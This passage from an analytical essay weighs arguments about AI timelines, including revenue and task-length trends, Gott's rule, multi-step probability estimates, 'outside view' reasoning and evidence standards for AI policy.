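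Narayanan and Kapoor also ask people not to overreact to news that favours their view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes a surge of interest in that view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, and calls it strange that one product could change anybody's mind about the path of AI. The advice is sound, and it applies equally when a product impresses people.

Some readers find the word "normal" misleading. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe company heads handing most of their big decisions to AI. A system that could make those decisions well might meet many definitions of AGI. Someone could therefore share Narayanan's view of the economy and still expect AGI early.

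### The burden on late dates

In May 2026, Stefan Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argued that people with cautious instincts should no longer prefer long timelines. His argument can also be put as three premises:

1. A cautious forecaster relies on clear empirical trends, not on hunches or fragile chains of reasoning.
2. AI now has such trends, in the length of the tasks it can complete and in what customers pay for it.
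3. Plausible extensions of these trends make AI a large share of the economy within a decade, so a very long timeline requires growth to slow dramatically.

Schubert accepts the sceptics' premise 1 but uses it to argue that whoever predicts the slowdown has the burden of proof. He agrees that Cotra's report was not solid evidence by this standard, since comparing a brain with a training run requires a lot of theory. METR's time horizons require less, though he grants that the tasks are unusually well defined. Revenue requires the least, because it needs no theory of intelligence.

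He expects the objection that the revenue is hype. He answers that talk of bubbles makes more sense for share prices and investment than for consumption, and that it isn't cautious to assume that people who use AI every day are wrong about its value. I find this mostly persuasive, but some AI companies' customers are startups spending investors' money, so consumption and investment aren't entirely separate.

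Expert surveys are awkward for Schubert, because cautious people usually respect them. In one by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists expected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI was outperforming top humans at research and leadership by 2030. They expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force, compared with 61% now. Schubert gives these forecasts less weight than the trends because he thinks the economists hadn't considered the question much. A commenter, Kevin Kuruc, replied that the economists seemed to have been chosen because they work on it.

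Another commenter, David Mathers, noted that the survey doesn't conflict with early AGI. Respondents forecast what would follow, assuming extremely capable AI by 2030. The forecast changes are also larger than they look. Kuruc guesses that growth without AI might be about 1.75% by 2050, half the survey's figure. Jacob Peacock pointed out that even the Covid pandemic lowered labour force participation by only about three percentage points.

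### Does a trend need a cause?

Yarrow Bouchard, the most persistent critic in the discussion under Schubert's post, rejected the step from premise 2 to premise 3. A driver who presses the accelerator doesn't expect to pass the speed of light, because she knows what makes the car speed up and what limits its speed. Bouchard called extrapolation without such an explanation "mysticism". Someone who predicts that AI revenue will keep growing has to say what will happen to the technology, which a revenue chart doesn't show.

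Bouchard also cited share prices as a warning against extrapolating trends, since nobody can get rich by extending last year's price chart. The comparison is weak because investors bid up a share as soon as they expect it to rise, which removes the trend. Nothing similar happens to a company's revenue or to AI's performance on tasks, and short extrapolations of both have often worked.

A forecast that revenue will keep growing still needs a causal explanation, but so does a forecast that it will level off. More computing power and better algorithms explain much of AI's progress, and AI's help with research may now be adding to it. This explanation also gives a reason to expect progress to slow, because spending on computing can't outgrow the economy forever.

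Bouchard also objected that revenue growth fits several explanations, including a bubble and a useful but narrow technology that won't lead to AGI. As a hypothetical example, if such growth were 60% likely with AGI on the way and 20% likely with only narrow AI, the likelihood ratio would be 3, which is useful evidence for AGI but far from conclusive.

A commenter called JoshYou replied that companies that already earn billions almost never double their revenue in a year, but Anthropic had tripled its revenue in a quarter. JoshYou concluded that language models will be a much bigger business than the internet or smartphones unless something drastic intervenes, but didn't claim that this proves transformative AI is imminent. Craig Green took a middle position, that present-day AI could produce a lot of economic growth once companies learn to use it, even if technical problems hold up AGI. If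 he is right, Schubert's argument works better for large economic effects than for AGI, because revenue is good evidence of the former and rather poor evidence of the latter.

They also argued about time horizons. Bouchard cited critics of METR's chart, one of whom says that people should not update on it at all. Another commenter, Matrice Jacobine, replied that other organisations had found a doubling time of about four months on very different tasks. Bouchard objected that one of these had used METR's method, and Jacobine answered that it had used different tasks and different people for comparison. That rules out a fault specific to METR's tasks, but not one in the method itself. For instance, one of the other studies used only tasks whose instructions contain all the necessary information, which leaves out much of what makes ordinary work hard.

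### How far ahead a trend can carry a forecast

Any long extrapolation of the revenue trend has to assume some slowdown. An analyst whom JoshYou quotes says that, among fast-growing software companies, the growth rate falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. The table applies this rule to a company that starts with revenue of $45 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in May 2026, and is growing tenfold a year.

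| Years ahead | No slowdown | Growth rate falls by a third per doubling | Growth rate falls by half per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 billion | $310 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 | $45 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 8 | Impossible | $21 trillion | $3.5 trillion |

Without a slowdown, the company's revenue would exceed the world economy's output within four years. So everyone has to predict a slowdown, but they disagree about how soon it will come and how sharp it will be. The two versions of the rule differ by about a fifth after one year and by a factor of six after eight years. The rule comes from much smaller companies, which adds to the uncertainty.

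A similar limit applies to any trend whose cause is unclear. A rough rule associated with the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life. If it has lasted $T$ years, the chance that it lasts at least $s$ more is

$$\frac{T}{T+s}.$$

METR's series of time horizons covers about seven years. The rule gives the trend a 78% chance of lasting another two years, 58% for another five, and 26% for another twenty. A forecaster who understands what causes the trend can improve on these estimates by raising or lowering them.

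Forecasts of early arrival don't need the trend to last twenty years, though. METR didn't trust its own measurements beyond a time horizon of 16 hours. From there, the horizon must double 3.3 times to reach a working month (about 160 hours) and 10.3 times to reach ten working years (about 20,000 hours). Ten working years was Lifland's central requirement in 2025 for a superhuman coder. Reaching it would take 31 months if the horizon doubles every three months, as Schubert says, or 41 months if it doubles every four. Under Gott's rule, the trend has roughly a 70% chance of lasting that long.

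For dates around 2030, Schubert is right that a sceptic who expects the trend to break should explain why. But a sceptic can accept the trend and still argue that AI could complete ten-year tasks of METR's kind without being able to run a software company's projects. The trend is not evidence against that argument, so a forecaster who gives an early date needs other evidence. For dates around 2045, extrapolating the trend is not enough to support either side. Someone who expects transformative AI to take that long needs reasons for the delay, and someone who is sure it will have arrived by then also needs reasons for that confidence.

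### Multiplying the steps

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued that transformative AGI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. They meant AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, lists ten things that must happen and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

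| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
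| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The method is persuasive in large part because no single number in the table looks absurd. But the result is very sensitive to those numbers. Moving every probability halfway to 100% raises it to 12%, thirty times as much, and most of the new numbers would look reasonable too.

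Yudkowsky calls the usual mistake in such arguments the multiple-stage fallacy. People list the stages, give each a moderate probability, and are then impressed by how small the product is. He thinks the product comes out too low because people are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, leave out routes that skip a stage, and don't fully imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, even though success would often make the later ones more likely.

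His best-known example is a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. If Trump had a 50% chance at each stage, his chance of passing all six was $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. After he had survived the first few stages, 50% was too low for the next, because a candidate who gets that far is stronger than he had seemed.

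Allyn-Feuer and Sanders state their probabilities conditionally, so they didn't overlook the problem, but conditional probabilities are still hard to estimate well. If the first four steps have succeeded, AGI can already do an hour of human work for less than $25, and companies would have an enormous incentive to build chips and power stations. A 46% chance that they manage it might still be right, but the estimate has to assume those conditions rather than today's.

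People can also use the label as an excuse to ignore real obstacles. Each uncertain requirement does lower the overall probability, and experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts. That error makes a scenario such as *AI 2027* seem more probable than it is. Forecasters can check a long list of steps by also estimating the overall probability directly and comparing it with the product of the steps' probabilities.

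The choice of milestone matters here too. Removing the requirement for robots raises the product of the probabilities only to 0.7%, but AI that automated scientific research without robots could still transform the world. Schubert's cautious forecaster distrusts fragile multi-step arguments, and a forecast of a late date can rest on such an argument as easily as a forecast of an early one.

### What people mean by the "outside view"

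Forecasters also shift the burden by saying that the "outside view" favours a later date. Psychologists introduced the term to mean predicting from a reference class. Kokotajlo complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people now use it for many other things, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several models, correcting for a known bias, deferring to experts or crowds, and distrusting a claim because it sounds weird.

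Any of these methods could be called the outside view, but they give different answers about AI. Davidson's reference classes gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Extending METR's trend reaches most proposed requirements around 2030. Deferring to the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gives a median in the 2050s, and distrusting weird claims gives no date.

Kokotajlo's more serious objection is that using the name "outside view" for many different methods makes some of them seem better supported than they are. Experiments and forecasting tournaments support the use of reference classes for questions with many similar past cases, but they don't show that a feeling of weirdness predicts anything. He recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method. This is good advice, although forecasters would still have to decide which method to use.

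Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* relies on a reference class of this kind. Its authors spent their careers examining environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, and learned that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. That experience gives them a reason to start out doubtful about warnings of AI catastrophe. How much doubt it justifies depends on whether AI resembles nuclear power and climate change in the ways that made those predictions fail, which a record of failed warnings can't establish. They themselves recommend examining the particular route by which AI might cause a disaster.

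### Evidence before policy

Governments have to decide whether to act before anyone settles these questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

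*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* criticises an earlier edition for suggesting that governments might act on insufficient evidence. A commenter replied that leaving things as they are is also a decision. A court can have a formal burden of proof because a law assigns one, but no such rule requires keeping the status quo whenever the evidence about AI is poor.

The essay's author argued that a charity can spend its money on something with proven benefits instead of AI, which is a better answer than simply defending the status quo. Another commenter suggested that if one cause is ten times more certain than another, the less certain one should count for a hundred times less. This is the same reasoning as shrinking a forecast towards a prior, with weights in proportion to precision. If the error in one cause's estimate equals the spread of the prior and the error in the other's is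 ten times as large, the estimates get weights of 1/2 and 1/101, a factor of about 50. If the errors are instead one tenth of the prior's spread and the full spread, the weights differ by a factor of only about 2. So uncertainty can be a good reason to prefer the proven cause, but it doesn't always outweigh a much larger expected benefit.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating AI can keep that evidence from being produced. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research on whether smoking caused cancer. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Casper and his colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules, including independent risk assessments, incident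 reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Companies' good news can be as hard to check as their bad news. In May 2026 Google announced that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, found that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had copied existing software. Rabanser and his colleagues still counted the demonstration as some evidence that agents can work alone for long periods, and called for independent researchers to run such tests.

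Kapoor and Narayanan defend strict standards for the most drastic policies. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they objected that published probabilities of human extinction from AI have no sound basis in past cases or in theory. In a May 2026 essay on government intervention, they argue that a policy needs more justification if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They prefer to make society more resilient to misuse. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though the need for enriched uranium created a bottleneck. AI has no comparable bottleneck, so they expect attempts to keep it from spreading to be costly and only partly effective.

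Their scale rates voluntary testing of AI models before release as a fairly mild intervention that might give defenders time to prepare. Such testing is close to what Casper and his colleagues want. Most of the disagreement is therefore about restrictions with a high cost $C$ in the rule $p>C/L$, where an unreliable $p$ does the most damage.

Someone with strict standards actually has more to gain from rules that produce evidence. Suppose a restriction would cost 10 and prevent a loss of 100, and the chance of the loss is either 2% or 30%, with each equally likely. On average the restriction saves 16, so a government that goes by expected value would impose it and gain 6. An audit that revealed the true chance would let it act only in the 30% case, for an average gain of

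$$0.5\times(30-10)=10.$$

The audit is worth 4 to that government. It is worth all 10 to a government that refuses to act without proof, because such a government would gain nothing without it.

The case for demanding proof before acting assumes that the studies will be finished before any harm occurs. A government can wait for several rounds of studies with little risk if transformative AI is thirty years away, but if it is three years away, even the first good study may come too late. A government that waits because early dates are unproven is therefore relying on transformative AI arriving late.
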